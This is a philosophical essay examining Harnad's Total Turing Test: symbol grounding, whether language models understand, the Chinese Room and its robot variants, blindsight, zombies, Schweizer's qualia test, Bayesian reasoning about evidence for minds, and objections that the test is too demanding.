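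This explains why the output is useful to us, but not why it is so good. Harnad offers nine factors that might explain its quality, which he presents as hunches. One is that the pattern of what people say and don't say, across an enormous body of text, may resemble the world in a way that single words and sentences do not. Another comes from experiments showing that when people or neural networks learn a difficult category, its members come to seem more alike and non-members more different. Harnad wonders whether a similar sorting inside a language model partly makes up for the missing senses. A third draws on the linguist Noam Chomsky's suggestion that some rules of grammar are really limits on what people can think. If so, human writing would reflect those limits. The list also includes the dependence of T2 on T3, presumably because people who see and handle things wrote the texts. He thinks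 such regularities can narrow down what a model says, but cannot connect its words to anything except other words.

In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (December 2025), Harnad writes more bluntly that language models pass T2 "by cheating", using a superhuman database of texts written by people whose words are grounded.

The word "cheating" implies a broken rule, but T2 has no rule about how the candidate acquired its abilities. People also learn much of what they know from other people's writing. The charge makes more sense given that Harnad wants the test to check an explanation of human abilities. No human learned to talk by processing more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, so we may learn little about ourselves from a machine that did. That is a good reason not to treat a language model as a theory of the human mind, but it does not support the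 conjecture that a machine must have bodily capacities of its own before it can converse like a person. That conjecture has failed for conversations of the length tested so far. A weaker version is still tenable, in which somebody must have had a body, though not necessarily the machine.

The failure changes how Harnad can answer Hauser's dilemma. T3 is not redundant, because passing a text-only test does not prove that a machine has robotic capacity. But a machine without that capacity may still be good at conversation. This leaves Harnad with the reply about real understanding, which his current critics dispute.

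Harnad reports in *Language writ large* that when he spoke at Mila, the Montreal institute where the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio works, Bengio said that language models do understand, though theirs is "another kind" of understanding. Bengio also thought some words may get their meaning from how people use them and not only from what they stand for. *Understanding AI* (2024) goes further and argues that the models already have an elementary semantic grounding, partly because large amounts of text somehow mirror the world. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) concludes that their understanding is duplicated, not merely simulated. The philosopher Reto Gubelmann denies that the grounding problem applies to language models at all. In *GPT on Gubelmann on Harnad on Symbol Grounding*, Harnad replies that understanding words requires the capacity to detect and interact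 with the things they stand for.

That reply restates the disputed premise. Harnad's hunch that text resembles the world at scale is also close to what *Understanding AI* says about mirroring, but he counts the resemblance as a help to performance, whereas his opponents count it as a modest kind of grounding. Further conversation with a language model could not settle which of them is right, because they agree about what the models can produce in conversation. Testing can settle whether a given machine can find the hamburger, and nobody claims that a text-only model can.

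Bengio also made a more practical point, that the methods that produced fluent text could extend to the senses and eventually to movement, and that engineers were already extending them. Harnad objects that grounding only works from the bottom up, and that attaching a camera, wheels and arms to a language model would at best produce a toy. He uses the word "cat" as an example. The language model already lists "small felid" among a cat's features, while the robotic part, which has learned about cats by meeting them, has no such word. He thinks the robotic part could only look things up, like "a toddler T3 armed with a dictionary". His argument is stricter in tone than *Vector Grounding?*, though in both the machine has to learn its basic categories by dealing with the things themselves.

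It is not clear why the order should matter so much. The dictionary circle shows that some words need a connection to things, but not that the connection has to come before the definitions. Someone who had memorised a Chinese dictionary without understanding it, and then spent a year in Beijing learning what its 1,000 basic words stood for, could work out many others without opening the book again. Harnad's own network analysis implies that a machine could do the same. His argument is stronger when he says that pointing a camera at 1,000 objects is not enough, because recognising a category means being able to do the right thing with new members of it in unfamiliar surroundings. But that is an objection to shallow learning, and it applies equally to a robot that learns to handle things before it learns to talk.

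## Whether a robot body escapes the Chinese Room

Harnad's remaining argument for T3 is that Searle's objection does not apply to it. Searle answered the robot reply in 1980 by imagining himself inside the robot. Harnad thinks this answer fails because the man in the robot does only part of what the robot does.

### The dilemma about seeing

Harnad thinks the Chinese Room gets around the other-minds problem only because strong AI treats the hardware as irrelevant. Searle can therefore take the candidate's place by running its program himself, and report that he understands nothing. Harnad calls this "Searle's periscope", and it gives a view into another mind only when the candidate is supposed to have that mind purely because of its program.

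To find out whether the periscope works on a robot, Harnad asks about seeing instead of understanding. A robot that passes T3 must have sensors, which perform transduction: they convert physical energy, such as light, into another form. To repeat his argument, Searle has to do everything the robot does internally and still not see. He has two options:

1. He can take only the output of the sensors, perhaps a stream of symbols, and work on that. He sees nothing, but he is not doing everything the robot does, because the sensors do some of it. His report therefore does not settle whether the whole robot sees.
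2. He can do the sensors' work himself by looking at whatever is in front of the robot. But then he sees it.

Harnad (1993) writes in *Artificial Life* that "all bets are off" when a person can carry out only part of a system. He says any other sense would have served as well as sight.

Harnad shows that there is more to a T3 robot than symbol manipulation, which is not surprising, since symbols alone cannot pick up an object. He concludes that there is also more to the mind than symbol manipulation, but he has not shown that the robot's additional parts contribute anything to a mind. By his own account, even a single optical sensor is immune to Searle's argument. That includes the sensor that opens a bank's doors, which nobody thinks has a mind. Harnad's argument therefore removes an objection to T3 but gives us no reason to think that a robot that passes has a mind. Harnad (2011) accepted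 this in an online discussion, writing that passing T3 no more entails understanding than passing T2 does.

The second option also proves less than it seems to. Searle sees the scene with his own eyes and brain, so his seeing is not evidence that the robot sees. It also doesn't show that anyone understands Chinese, because he could look at a statue of the Buddha and hand out the correct characters by rule without being able to read them, though in time he might notice which characters went with which sights. Harnad treats seeing and understanding as versions of one question, whether there is "somebody home". Readers who think the questions are separate will want a separate argument about words, for which Harnad has to rely on symbol grounding.

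### Blindsight

Hauser thinks Harnad has overlooked a third option. Some people with brain damage have blindsight, meaning they can correctly answer questions about things in front of them while reporting that they see nothing. A robot's sensors have to convert light, but Harnad's description doesn't require them to do it consciously. So Searle could do the sensors' work by blindsight. He would then be doing everything the robot does, without consciously seeing.

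Hauser concludes that the Chinese Room argument works against both T2 and T3 or against neither. If blindsight is a real but unconscious kind of seeing, then the man in the Chinese Room may have a real but unconscious understanding of Chinese, and neither test has a counterexample. If only conscious seeing is real seeing, then Searle has done all the robot's work without seeing, and T3 has the same kind of counterexample as T2. Hauser does not think seeing or understanding has to be conscious, so he thinks neither test has a counterexample.

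Harnad replied in 2001 that Searle's argument threatens only systems whose physical make-up is supposed to be irrelevant, and that a robot's body is relevant. This difference is real. If a program produces understanding wherever it runs, one failure refutes the claim, so Searle's failure to understand counts against the computer as well. A man with blindsight does not count against a robot in the same way, because his damaged visual system and the robot's camera are different physical things. His visual system may convert light without awareness even if the camera is part of a system that sees.

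But Harnad weakened this reply in advance. In his 1993 paper he allowed T3 "a kind of implementation-independence" of its own. He thought there are probably many ways to convert light besides those found in nature, and that we have equal reason to believe that each design that passes T3 has a mind. If any working sensor will do, the eyes of a man with blindsight should do too. Hauser's example therefore counts against the claim that whatever passes T3 must consciously see, but Harnad doesn't make that claim. He says no test can guarantee a mind and T3 is the best one available.

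Hauser is right that neither T2 nor T3 guarantees consciousness, but T2 is more vulnerable to the Chinese Room. Searle's argument is about programs alone, and a program alone might pass T2, whereas passing T3 also requires a body.

### Searle in the robot's skull

Hauser does not explain how a man with blindsight would convert the output of his eyes into a form he could look up in the rules. In *The Failures of Computationalism*, Searle gives an example that avoids this problem. The paper, which Schweizer dates to 1994 and Harnad to 1993, exists in two versions, and only one contains the example.

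Searle imagines himself in a Chinese Room inside the skull of a very big robot, where he has replaced the computer that used to control it. Devices in the skull convert light into Chinese symbols, Searle works on the symbols by following rules, and his output makes the robot announce in Chinese that it has just seen a big fat Buddha. Searle has not seen a Buddha, and he says the robot hasn't either.

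This is the first option in Harnad's dilemma, and Harnad would object that the sensors are not part of Searle. So Searle makes them part of himself. He supposes that damage to his visual cortex, the brain region that processes signals from the eyes, has left him totally blind, but that the light-sensitive cells in his eyes still work and now serve as the robot's sensors. Searle still sees nothing. If Harnad insists that Searle is still not the whole system, Searle thinks Harnad's thesis is in danger of becoming trivial, because any system identical with Searle has a mind because it has his biology, and tests and computation are irrelevant.

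The borrowed cells show that Harnad stated the second option too simply, since a man's own eyes can convert light for a robot while he sees nothing. But this does not make Searle the whole robot. Harnad asked him to do everything the robot does, and it does not matter whose body contains the sensors. The cells convert the light and Searle still works on the result, as he would if he strapped the robot's camera to his chest.

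Harnad's thesis is also not trivial. He argues that Searle can speak for the robot only if the robot does nothing that Searle does not do. This limits what the thought experiment can prove, whether or not any robot ever has a mind. Harnad can argue this without claiming that only a physical copy of Searle could have a mind.

In the other version of the paper, Searle (1993) leaves out the borrowed cells and grants that the Chinese Room may not refute T3. "Maybe so, but who cares?" he writes. An electric engine and a petrol engine can deliver the same power through different internal processes, so he sees no reason to infer a mind from behaviour. He also calls Harnad's appeal to transduction ad hoc, because he thinks Harnad chose it to block the argument and not because Harnad had studied how brains cause minds.

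In *Harnad responds*, Harnad points out that much of the nervous system is devoted to sensing and movement, and that a robot needs sensors to pass T3 anyway. The second point answers Searle's complaint for anyone who has other reasons to adopt T3, such as the convergence argument. But the complaint is fair against anyone who adopts T3 because it escapes the Chinese Room, since a test does not become better evidence of a mind just because one thought experiment fails to refute it.

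### The robot as a system

Searle's claim that the robot saw nothing does not follow from his own failure to see. The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised the underlying problem in a 1980 commentary on Searle's original paper. According to Schweizer, Dennett called programs that only converse "bed-ridden" and suggested treating the entire robot as the system that may or may not understand.

This makes the systems reply stronger for T3 than it was for T2. In the Chinese Room, everything that enters or leaves the system is writing that Searle handles. In T3, light from a hamburger enters the robot's camera and the robot's hand picks the hamburger up. Searle sees neither event. The characters he handles pass between parts of the robot and are not the inputs and outputs that the judges assess. The robot's success was never supposed to show that a worker inside it understands Chinese, so Searle's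 ignorance of Chinese is not an objection.

According to Schweizer, Searle answered both Dennett and Harnad by claiming that he could in principle realise the whole robot himself and still not understand Chinese. His paper on Harnad claims less than this, since Searle replaces the computer and lends his eyes, but the robot keeps its own motors. Schweizer doubts that the stronger claim describes a real possibility. He grants it anyway, and argues that Searle's conclusion still does not follow:

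1. Searle, meaning a body and brain, realises the whole robot.
2. Searle, meaning a conscious subject, does not understand Chinese.
3. So the whole robot does not understand Chinese.

The argument is invalid because "Searle" means different things in the two premises. It would work only if the physical system lacked everything the conscious subject lacked. Schweizer gives a counterexample in which someone tells the robot in Chinese to raise its right hand and hop on its left foot. Searle the conscious subject cannot obey, because he does not know what the words mean. But the physical system raises its hand and hops, as it must to pass T3.

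Schweizer is right that Searle has failed to produce a counterexample and that Searle's side now needs a better argument. He does not claim that hopping on command proves the system understands, and it doesn't. Searle also argues that the room has no more means than he does of getting from symbols to meanings, and that the same is true of the robot. But the robot has sensors and limbs that connect it to the things its symbols stand for. Searle may be right that these connections contribute nothing to a mind, but that is a claim about what causes minds, which the Chinese Room doesn't establish.

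Schweizer's diagnosis creates a difficulty for Harnad because it also applies to the man who memorises the rules in the original argument. On this diagnosis, the physical system answers questions in Chinese even though the conscious subject cannot, which is close to what McCarthy said in 1980. Schweizer can accept this because he has another reason to reject T2: a machine that only converses cannot connect the word "hamburger" with hamburgers. Harnad shares that reason, but he also wants the man's ignorance of Chinese to count against any program that passes T2. He therefore has to argue that a second mind in the man's head is too far-fetched to take seriously. He says that people develop multiple personalities after childhood abuse, not after memorising meaningless symbols.

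That judgement of plausibility is reasonable, but it would count just as much against a robot if one man could do everything the robot does. Harnad's defence of T3 therefore depends on Searle being unable to do the sensors' work without seeing, whereas Schweizer's defence does not.

### Sensors that supply digits

Boyle (1993), in *Transduction and Degree of Grounding*, challenges Harnad's defence by describing a robot whose camera feeds bitmaps, which are images stored as grids of digits, to an ordinary symbol-manipulating program. Motors carry out the program's decisions. Boyle sees no reason in advance why this robot could not pass T3. It would also be immune to the Chinese Room argument, since Searle could not be the camera. Yet Boyle finds it no more plausible that this robot has a mind than that Searle's room has one. The program compares the digits with the conditions of its rules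 and acts on whichever rule matches, regardless of what the digits depict or whether they came from a camera.

Harnad answered that nobody can say in advance how much of a successful robot's processing will be digital and how much will be analog, meaning continuous. He guessed that neural networks would learn the categories and a program would combine the categories' names. He also repeated that immunity to Searle's argument does not guarantee that a robot has a mind.

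In 1991, however, Harnad had warned against imagining a T3 robot as a symbol-manipulator that does everything important, with a few simple sensors added. Many robots today are built much like this. Their cameras supply numbers, a digital chip runs a neural network on those numbers, and the results control the motors. Harnad thought Searle could work through a digital simulation of a neural network step by step, but could not do what a physical one does, since its units all operate at once. Most neural networks now run as programs on digital chips, so in principle Searle could do everything such a robot does between the camera and the motors.

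If Searle ran the robot's program himself, his failure to see would count against anyone who thinks the program alone makes the robot see, but not against someone who thinks the whole robot sees. The robot would escape Searle's argument only because of its sensors and motors, and it is hard to believe that these parts determine whether it has a mind. Dietrich, in *The Ubiquity of Computation*, denies that transduction is special enough to block the Chinese Room argument.

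### Simulated robots

A simulated robot in a simulated world has no real sensors, so it lacks even this protection. The computer scientist David Powers suggested a virtual form of T3. In another comment, titled *Harnad responds*, Harnad called it "just another TT", his name at the time for the text-only test. The robot, the light and the hamburger all consist of symbols, which Searle could work through by hand without seeing anything, so the Chinese Room argument counts against this program having a mind if it counts against any program having one.

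Harnad's 1993 paper defends the same conclusion with analogies. A simulation of the solar system can predict where the planets will be, but nothing in it moves, and a virtual furnace is not hot. He calls such programs "symbolic oracles", because we can use them to learn about real things. Chris Langton, who edited the paper's volume, had challenged him in conversation to suppose that a simulation of the early Earth evolved simple life, then mammals, and eventually Langton and Harnad themselves, having that same conversation. Harnad accepted that every property of the real world might have a counterpart in the simulation, but still denied that anything in it would be alive, because the program would contain only symbols that we could interpret as living things.

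The comparison with the furnace does not settle the matter. A simulated furnace does not heat anything, but a simulated calculator does add. The two sides disagree about whether thinking is more like heating or more like adding, and Harnad's main reason for choosing heating is the Chinese Room. Anyone who is not convinced by Searle can therefore reject the comparison too.

Harnad allowed that a good enough simulation might teach engineers how to build a real robot that passes T3. Only the real robot's symbols would be grounded, and he thought building it would take more than unplugging the virtual robot from its world and plugging it into ours. For narrow skills such as walking, engineers now often train a control program in simulation and then load it into a physical robot.

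This practice raises a difficult question for Harnad. The same program could go through the same steps on the same digits, whether they came from a simulated camera or a real one. By his account, the system with the simulated camera is only a set of symbols, while the one with the real camera might have a mind if it could do everything people do. Yet he also holds that thoughts get their meaning entirely from what it is like to have them, and it is not clear why the source of the digits should affect that. He could reply that the comparison will never arise because no robot with a wholly digital core will ever pass T3, but that would be a prediction about engineering, which the Chinese Room does not support.

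## What passing would show about having a mind

Suppose a robot passes T3, living among people for decades without anyone catching it doing something a person would not do. A critic can still object that we could never falsify the claim that it has a mind, since no observation could show it to be wrong. Harnad agrees but thinks the test is worth having anyway.

### Two claims, only one of them testable

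"This robot passes T3" is an ordinary empirical claim. Observers can never fully confirm it, but they can refute it by finding a case where the robot fails.

Harnad argued in 1991 that no observation can settle whether a robot has a mind, because every possible observation fits both a robot that has experiences and one that merely behaves as if it had them. Suppose the robot cries out when someone burns its hand, and engineers trace the cry from the heat sensor through the control system to the loudspeaker. Their account would be just as accurate if the robot felt nothing. The same is true of a complete account of the pain system in a human brain, so this is the other-minds problem. The claim that other people have minds is equally unfalsifiable, and hardly anyone gives up believing it, so unfalsifiability is not a special defect of T3.

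Harnad thinks we can't infer minds the way physicists infer superstrings, the unobserved, tiny vibrating strings that some theories take to be the basic stuff of matter. A theory built on superstrings needs them to make its predictions, but a complete theory of how the robot works would make the same predictions without mentioning experience. In 2001 Harnad made the same comparison with quarks, imagined as particles that nobody could ever detect. A rival theory could leave out quarks only if it included something else to explain the same effects. A theory of the robot could leave out experience without replacing it, because the mechanism already causes everything the robot does. Harnad thinks that if experience had effects of its own, that would be a kind of telekinesis, with minds moving matter.

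He adds that once a physical theory explains all the data, no one is affected by whether quarks really exist, but whether the robot feels pain matters a great deal to the robot. So the question about the robot is more important, although we have less evidence to answer it.

The comparison with quarks assumes that experience is something over and above the mechanism, which many philosophers deny. If pain simply is a certain physical state, then engineers who mention that state have already mentioned the pain, and it is as much a part of their explanation as quarks are of explanations in physics. Harnad knows this view and rejects it because he thinks a complete physical account would still leave out subjectivity. The comparison will not persuade readers who don't already agree with him about that.

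### How no evidence could be better evidence

Harnad wrote in 1991 that there is "in fact no evidence" that anyone else has a mind. He also wrote that T3 is a better test than T2 and gives us the best chance of finding the physical conditions for having a mind. Hauser finds this combination incoherent and asks, "how can no evidence be better?" He argues that any useful test, scientific or practical, has to raise the probability of whatever it tests for.

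Probability theory makes the objection precise. According to Bayes' rule:

odds of a mind after a pass = odds before × (chance of passing with a mind ÷ chance of passing without one)

If the two chances are equal, the fraction is 1, and passing doesn't change the probability that the candidate has a mind, whatever we believed beforehand. The table below uses invented figures and starts with a 10 per cent probability that the candidate has a mind.

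| Kind of test | Chance of passing with a mind | Chance of passing without one | Probability of a mind after a pass | Probability of a mind after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Weak evidence | 50% | 40% | 12% | 8% |
| Stronger evidence | 50% | 10% | 36% | 6% |

If T2 and T3 both belong in the first row, T3 is no better than T2 as a test for minds, no matter how much harder it is to pass. If T3 is better, it must belong in a lower row, and passing it is evidence of a mind.

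In his 2001 reply to Hauser, Harnad said that we never have positive evidence of consciousness except in our own case, but that if a candidate can be distinguished from us, this could count as negative evidence. These claims are inconsistent. The probability before the test is an average of the probabilities after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely each result is. So if a failure would lower it, a pass must raise it, as in the second and third rows. In *Can a Machine Be Conscious?*, Harnad (2003) wrote that robots able to pass probably can feel, although we can never be sure and can never explain how or why. It is hard to see why this would be probable if passing is no evidence.

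Harnad would do better to say that nobody can measure how strong the evidence is. Doctors can check a blood test on patients whose disease a biopsy has already confirmed or ruled out. Nobody can check T3 this way, because that would take a group of robots already known to have minds and another already known to lack them. The figures in the table could come only from a theory of what minds depend on, and people disagree about that. Hauser's argument shows that a pass must count for something if T3 is a test for minds, but not how much.

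### A target instead of a detector

Harnad's main answer to Hauser is that T3 is better in another sense. It tests everything T2 tests and more, so it gives observers more chances to see a candidate fail. It is also a better guide for working out how people do what they do. *Minds, Brains and Turing* (Harnad, 2012) describes Turing's contribution as an agenda for cognitive science, which is to design a causal system that can pass the test.

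On this reading, Hauser's objection loses its force. A pass would show that engineers had found a mechanism that can produce everything people do, which would be an enormous achievement even if nobody ever learned whether the robot felt anything. A pass would not show that people work by the same mechanism, though according to Harnad's convergence argument, few alternatives should remain.

Harnad does not keep to this reading, however. In the same 2001 paper he insists that without the question of whether the candidate has a mind, the test would test nothing and merely list what a particular machine can do. Other writers still treat T3 as a way of finding minds. *React to This (RTT)* (2025), which proposes a nonverbal test for robots, says T3 is needed to evaluate whether a system might have a mind. Hauser's objection does apply to anyone who uses T3 for this purpose while denying that behaviour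 is evidence.

### Passing by luck

In 1994, the philosopher and AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord set out what he called the argument from serendipity. As Saygin and colleagues explain it, a very simple machine produces random English sentences that, by luck, are sensible replies to everything the judge says. A robot that talked and moved at random could pass T3 in the same way if its words and movements happened to fit each other and the situation.

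Like Block's lookup table, this machine counts against passing as a definition of having a mind, but it barely weakens passing as evidence. Suppose, generously, that one in every thousand random sentences would be an acceptable reply. The chance of ten acceptable replies in a row is then 1 in 10^30, and the chance of fifty is 1 in 10^150. A robot also has to get its movements right, and keep doing so for years. Hauser remarked about the Chinese Room that the mere logical possibility of a counterexample does not invalidate an empirical test, and the same is true here.

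Bringsjord was concerned with what is logically possible, however unlikely. He used the same argument against a test devised by Peter Kugel, in which the player must win infinitely many rounds of a guessing game. The probability of random guesses being right forever would ordinarily be zero, so only someone who wanted a logical guarantee would worry about them. By Harnad's definition, the lucky robot hasn't passed T3 anyway, because it lacks the required capacity and the judges have made a mistake.

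Deliberate trickery is a more realistic worry than luck. In *Creativity, the Turing test, and the (better) Lovelace test* (2001), Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci argue that the Turing Test's structure encourages builders to fool judges with shallow symbol manipulation. They propose, roughly, that a machine should instead produce something its makers cannot account for. Harnad would draw the opposite lesson, since he wants makers to be able to explain how their machine works. Meeting either requirement would not be enough for makers to know whether their machine felt anything.

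### Zombies and zombanimals

In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves exactly like a conscious one but has no experiences. Bringsjord, Caporale and Noel (2000), in *Animals, Zombanimals, and the Total Turing Test*, apply the idea to animals. They propose a separate version of T3 for each species, so that a judge might face a rat and a robot built to pass for a rat, and have to say which is which. They think these versions are a better measure of AI than Turing's test, because AI seems to have the means to reach the level of an artificial animal but not that of an artificial person. A zombanimal is a robot that behaves like an animal and feels nothing. Applied to such robots, the zombie argument runs roughly like this:

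1. Engineers could build a robot that behaved just like a rat, and could explain everything it did without mentioning feelings.
2. Such a robot could therefore feel nothing and still pass the rat version of T3.
3. So passing that test does not show that a candidate feels anything.

The conclusion is true if "show" means "prove", and Harnad accepts it for people as well as rats. But the argument gives no reason to think that the robot rat is a zombie. A complete neuroscience of real rats might also explain everything they do without any appeal to feelings, and few people would conclude that rats feel nothing. Someone who concludes this only about the robot needs a further reason, presumably that it is made of the wrong materials or works in the wrong way inside.

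Today's robot animals do far less than the animals they imitate, so our confidence that they are zombies is little evidence that a robot able to do everything a rat does would be one too.

In *What It Feels Like To Hear Voices* (2008), an essay in memory of the psychologist Julian Jaynes, Harnad writes that a robot that lived as one of us for a lifetime might still be a zombie, and that nobody else could be certain either way. Harnad asks whether Jaynes, who would never kick a dog, would have kicked the robot.

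### Schweizer's test for felt experience

A robot might pass T3 without having to say much about its experiences. In "Could There be a Turing Test for Qualia?" (in *Revisiting Turing and His Test*, edited by Müller and Ayesh, 2012), Schweizer considers whether questioning the robot about them would help. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to taste wine.

The paper relies on Ned Block's distinction between two kinds of consciousness. A state is access-conscious if its information is directly available for speech, reasoning and action. It is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Schweizer imagines handing the robot a platter with a banana, a boiled egg, a teapot and a hamburger, and asking it to throw the piece of fruit out of the window. To do this, the robot needs information about which object is the fruit, where its own arm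 is and where the window is. So he thinks passing T3 establishes access consciousness. It doesn't establish phenomenal consciousness, because the robot could use all this information while feeling nothing, and even a sleepwalker might conceivably pass.

Schweizer's proposed test, the Q3T, adds relentless questioning about the robot's inner life. The robot and the judge look at the same paintings, listen to the same concertos and drink the same wine, and the robot has to discuss its impressions for as long as the judge likes. In his example, they watch a sunset over the Pacific. The judge pinches the robot when its description becomes too lyrical, then secretly stirs Marmite into its Chardonnay to see how it reacts. Schweizer expects a sleepwalker to fail this test or wake up during it, and he thinks it would be remarkable if a fake could pass.

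That confidence is harder to share now. People have written so much about sunsets, wine and sadness that a language model trained on their writing can discuss these experiences at length whether or not it has any. The Marmite is a better check than the conversation because the robot has to detect it. But detecting it requires only a chemical sensor and the right reaction, which by Schweizer's account establish access consciousness at most.

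Schweizer concludes that passing the Q3T would be extremely powerful evidence, equal to the behavioural evidence we have about other people, but still not sufficient. He considers a reply based on the work of the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, who argued that some human abilities, such as planning and learning unfamiliar tasks, seem to require conscious awareness of oneself. If the robot has the same abilities, perhaps it must have experiences too. Schweizer answers that access consciousness could in principle support these abilities. Human qualia might be "phenomenal overkill", a rich biological resource that happened to be available to evolution, while engineers might find something simpler that does the same job.

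Failing the test would not prove that a robot has no mind either. Schweizer points out that a robot might have qualia so different from ours that its honest descriptions of them would reveal that it was a robot.

### Whether matching the brain would add evidence

If behaviour can't distinguish the robot from a person, only an internal difference could justify treating them differently. Schweizer thinks the physical structure of the brain could provide one. Conscious states, he argues, are actual events in time, whereas a computation is an abstract pattern that can run on very different materials. Two machines running the same program may have nothing physical in common inside, so the program can't produce the same experience in both. He concludes that experience must depend on intrinsic physical properties, which the brain has and the robot may lack. We could then consistently attribute qualia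 to other people but not to the robot.

The step in Schweizer's argument from "abstract" to "unable to produce anything" is too quick. Two clocks made of different materials can have parts that affect one another in the same pattern, and that pattern is a real fact about how each clock works. Someone who thinks experience depends on causal organisation can say the same of brains and robots. The argument may also support a stricter test than T4, which allows synthetic materials. If the brain's materials matter, only T5 would be certain to include what is needed.

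Harnad's main argument against T4 is that we can't tell which details of the brain matter without first relating them to what people do. In 1991 he also appealed to convergence, calling T4 "methodologically supererogatory", meaning it asks for more than the method requires. T4 wouldn't solve the original problem either, since a T4 robot could still be a zombie as far as any observer could tell.

Hauser gives further reasons not to rely on brains. Arguing that other people have minds because they have brains like mine generalises from a single case. Even if I know that my mind needs a brain, I don't know that having a brain is enough. And anyone who accepts the Chinese Room argument believes that a man with a normal human brain can behave as if he understood Chinese without understanding it.

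Bringsjord objected that T4 is chauvinistic, since it would exclude a mind that worked differently from ours. According to Saygin and colleagues, he considered a milder version in which only the flowcharts of the two brains must match, but called it an "impracticable nightmare" because nobody would know how to carry it out.

These objections are good reasons not to make T4 a requirement for having a mind, but they are weaker against treating a T4 match as additional evidence. Suppose someone is 60 per cent confident that having all our abilities is enough for having a mind, 30 per cent confident that a mind also needs the brain's internal workings, and 10 per cent confident that it needs the brain's biological materials as well. This person should be 60 per cent confident that a silicon robot that passes T3 has a mind, and 90 per cent confident that a T4 robot made of synthetic materials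 has one, because the T4 robot has what the first two views require.

This reasoning does not depend on knowing which details of the brain matter, because the T4 robot reproduces all of the brain's workings. Harnad's point about our ignorance therefore supports T4, because the less we know about which details matter, the safer it is to include them all. He could reply that the 30 per cent is a guess that no observation could confirm. That is true, but the 60 per cent is also such a guess, and therefore so is whatever confidence we place in a robot that passes only T3.

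## Whether the Total Turing Test demands too much

Every cat would fail T3, and every robot so far has failed it. Failing shows that something has no mind only if passing is necessary for having one. If passing is sufficient but not necessary, anything that passes has a mind, but something that fails may have one too. Similarly, anyone who wins an Olympic marathon is fit, but so are many people who never win one.

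Critics of T3 have complained that it is too demanding as a necessary condition for having a mind, because it would rule out things that have minds. They have also complained that it is too demanding as a sufficient condition. Using it that way would not lead us to wrong conclusions, but we might hardly ever be able to reach one.

### What Turing and Harnad thought a failure would show

Turing considered the objection that the odds in his game are "weighted too heavily against the machine". He thought it very strong, but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine played well anyway. Hauser takes this to suggest that Turing meant passing to be something like a sufficient condition. An unfairly hard exam may fail candidates who deserve to pass, but this is no reason to doubt a pass.

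If a pass is evidence of a mind, a failure must be evidence against one, but it can be very weak. Suppose a candidate has a 10 per cent probability of having a mind before the test, and that one in a thousand candidates with minds would pass, but only one in a million without minds would. A pass would then raise the probability to about 99 per cent, while a failure would lower it only to 9.99 per cent. Hauser thinks we should treat Turing's test in roughly this way.

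Harnad's view is harder to pin down. In 1986 he wrote in AIList Digest that his test "amounts to equating intelligence with total performance capacities" like ours, which would make passing both necessary and sufficient for intelligence. Three years later he said only that a mechanism that fails "need not be assigned a mind", which leaves open whether it has one. In 2001 he did treat failure as evidence against a mind, calling it "a safe bet" that no robot of the time had one because their abilities were so rudimentary. But in the same paper he says he believes all animals with nervous tissue have minds, and no nonhuman animal could pass the human test.

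Hauser reads Harnad as claiming that anything with any mental properties must be able to pass T3. This fits how Harnad treats machines, but not what he believes about animals. The most consistent reading is that a complete model of the human mind must pass T3, but that something could have a mind of some kind without passing it.

### Animals and disabled people

Hauser argues that if failing the Total Turing Test shows that a computer's apparent mental abilities are not real, we must say the same about cats, which would also fail it. Likewise, eagles would only behave as if they saw rabbits. And if a cat's mental abilities are real but not human, a computer's might also be real but not human.

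The test could also exclude blind, deaf and paralysed people. Harnad anticipated the objection about blindness and replied that it is better to "first capture the normal case" and model its pathologies later. He added that a body can lose its sight and keep its mind, but this does not show that anyone could build a model that only sees. He also doubted that a body could lose all its senses and still have a mind.

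Hauser objects that there is no normal case to capture. Many blind people hear better than most sighted people, dogs have a better sense of smell than any of us, and bats find their way by echoes. No one person can do most of the things that people can do. Harnad can answer this last point, since he asks only for the abilities of an undistinguished person. But his reply about blindness is advice to engineers about what to build first, which doesn't help a judge decide what to conclude about a robot that does everything a blind person does. Such a robot fails the test as defined, but by the parity argument it deserves the same benefit of the doubt as a blind person.

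In AIList Digest, Harnad allowed versions of the Total Turing Test for other species, and even for people with conditions such as paralysis, aphasia and coma. He warned that we may lack the knowledge and intuitions to judge other species, and that the versions for impaired people would probably not be valid. In the coma version, for example, a shop-window dummy would pass because it does everything a comatose patient does, so passing would not be evidence of a mind.

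In 2001 Harnad proposed that each species could have its own hierarchy of tests, with toy models of molluscs, mice and monkeys as well as of people. He still thought it reasonable for testing to end with our own species, because the less other animals resemble us, the less sure we are that they have minds. This lets him answer the argument about cats, since a cat fails the human test but passes the cat test. Today's robots, which he describes as functionally closer to mud than to molluscs, cannot pass the test for any species.

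The reply works for robots that imitate animals badly. It doesn't help with a machine whose mind is unlike any animal's, because there is no original to compare it with. Hauser calls this "computer-type mentality". A test based on indistinguishability cannot detect such a mind, so failing the test is weak evidence that a machine has no mind.

### Testing one ability at a time

Hauser thinks that in practice we rely on what he calls partial Turing Tests, which check for one mental ability by looking for the performance that goes with it. We say that a child understands a story when she can answer questions about it, without testing her other abilities. He quotes the philosopher Fred Dretske, who pointed out that we don't deny that people can love just because they can't do differential calculus. Dretske thought it no more reasonable to deny that a computer understands stories just because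 it never has indigestion.

Hauser applies this to the machines of his day. He thinks people were speaking literally when they said that DOS, an early operating system for personal computers, recognised a command, but figuratively when they said it had erased their files because it hated them. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that "recognise" means something different when we say it of a computer.

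But partial tests are easy to cheat. Harnad's example in AIList Digest is a program that can do nothing except print "4" when someone types "How much is 2 + 2?" It gives the same answer a person would, but nobody would say it can add. Harnad concludes that only a test of everything people can do will separate intelligent performance from its look-alikes.

That is a much bigger remedy than the example requires. A judge could expose the program by asking for 2 + 3. Exposing a slightly better fake might take a few hundred sums, some in words, but it wouldn't require testing physical skills such as tying shoelaces. To establish that a machine has an ability, we need varied and unfamiliar tests of that ability. Whether having the ability involves a mind is a separate question, which partial tests don't settle. For example, most people who say that a smoke alarm detects smoke mean it literally,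 but don't think the alarm has a mind.

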